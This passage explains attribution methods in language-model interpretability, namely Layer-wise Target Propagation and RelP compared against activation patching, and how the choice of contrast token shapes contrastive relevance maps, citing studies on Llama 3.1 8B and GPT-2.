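A high correlation can also depend on a few components with large effects. *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, whose method passes back a single token's output vector, compared its scores with activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the same kind of task. The ordinary correlation was 0.80, but the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. For the heads with larger effects, the rank correlation was 0.905. Unlike a single logit, a logit difference also includes the effect of components that suppress the one competing token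 in the comparison.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied RelP to single feed-forward units in Llama 3.1 8B to explain the logit difference between singular and plural verb forms, such as "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". Keeping the 200 or so highest-scoring units and replacing all the others with their average activations preserved nearly all of the logit difference, while removing those 200 destroyed nearly all of it. RelP found smaller sets of units than integrated gradients in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten.

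Unlike Jafari and colleagues, they hold the attention weights fixed. They also show that RelP can work without a second prompt if each activation is compared with zero, in which case the score is ordinary relevance for a logit difference. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) also uses RelP to find units involved in verb agreement, but treats high scores only as hypotheses about which units have a causal effect.

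### Choosing the contrast token

A different contrast token can change the explanation completely, as "dog" and "stop" did for "barking". Yin and Neubig studied this on a larger scale by taking the ten most frequent words of each part of speech as targets and comparing each with 10,000 other tokens in 500 sentences. They then grouped the contrast tokens that produced similar maps. The groups often matched a grammatical or semantic distinction. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her", "herself" and similar words. For "black", one group was mostly colours and another was mostly nationalities and regions. GPT-2 relied on related words such as "relativity" to separate "black" from other colours, presumably because of black holes.

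Tan and colleagues found much less variation. For each of 12 errors, they tried three other contrast tokens, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens with the most positive relevance stayed the same. They conclude that their findings don't depend much on the exact choice of contrast token.

The two results are compatible. If $R^t$ is the map of the target and $R^c$ and $R^d$ are the maps of two contrast tokens, the two contrastive maps differ by

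$$(R^t - R^c) - (R^t - R^d) = R^d - R^c$$

When two contrastive maps share a target, the target's map cancels in their difference, so only the difference between the contrast tokens matters. Two tokens that would repair the same error in similar ways probably draw on much the same evidence. "Crying" and "walking" are wrong for different reasons, so their evidence overlaps less. The overlap that Tan and colleagues measured also covers only the evidence for the target, which both maps contain. The evidence for the contrast token, on the negative side of each map, should change more, and it determines whether a case counts as underweighting an instruction.

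Comparing the comma with "and" shows why the model used punctuation at all. If the contrast token were a full stop, most of the evidence for punctuation would cancel, and the map would show why the sentence continued. Neither contrast is right for every purpose, so anyone presenting a map needs to name the contrast token. Someone with no particular alternative in mind can use the weighted contrast, which compares the target with all other tokens, each weighted by its probability.

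The contrast token should also be one that the model might have chosen. When Tan and colleagues took a token from a stronger model or chose one by hand, it was either outside the smaller model's ten most probable tokens or among them but not identified as suitable. The map still explains a real logit difference, but the model's closest alternative may have been another wrong token, and the map would not show the evidence that separated that token from the model's choice.
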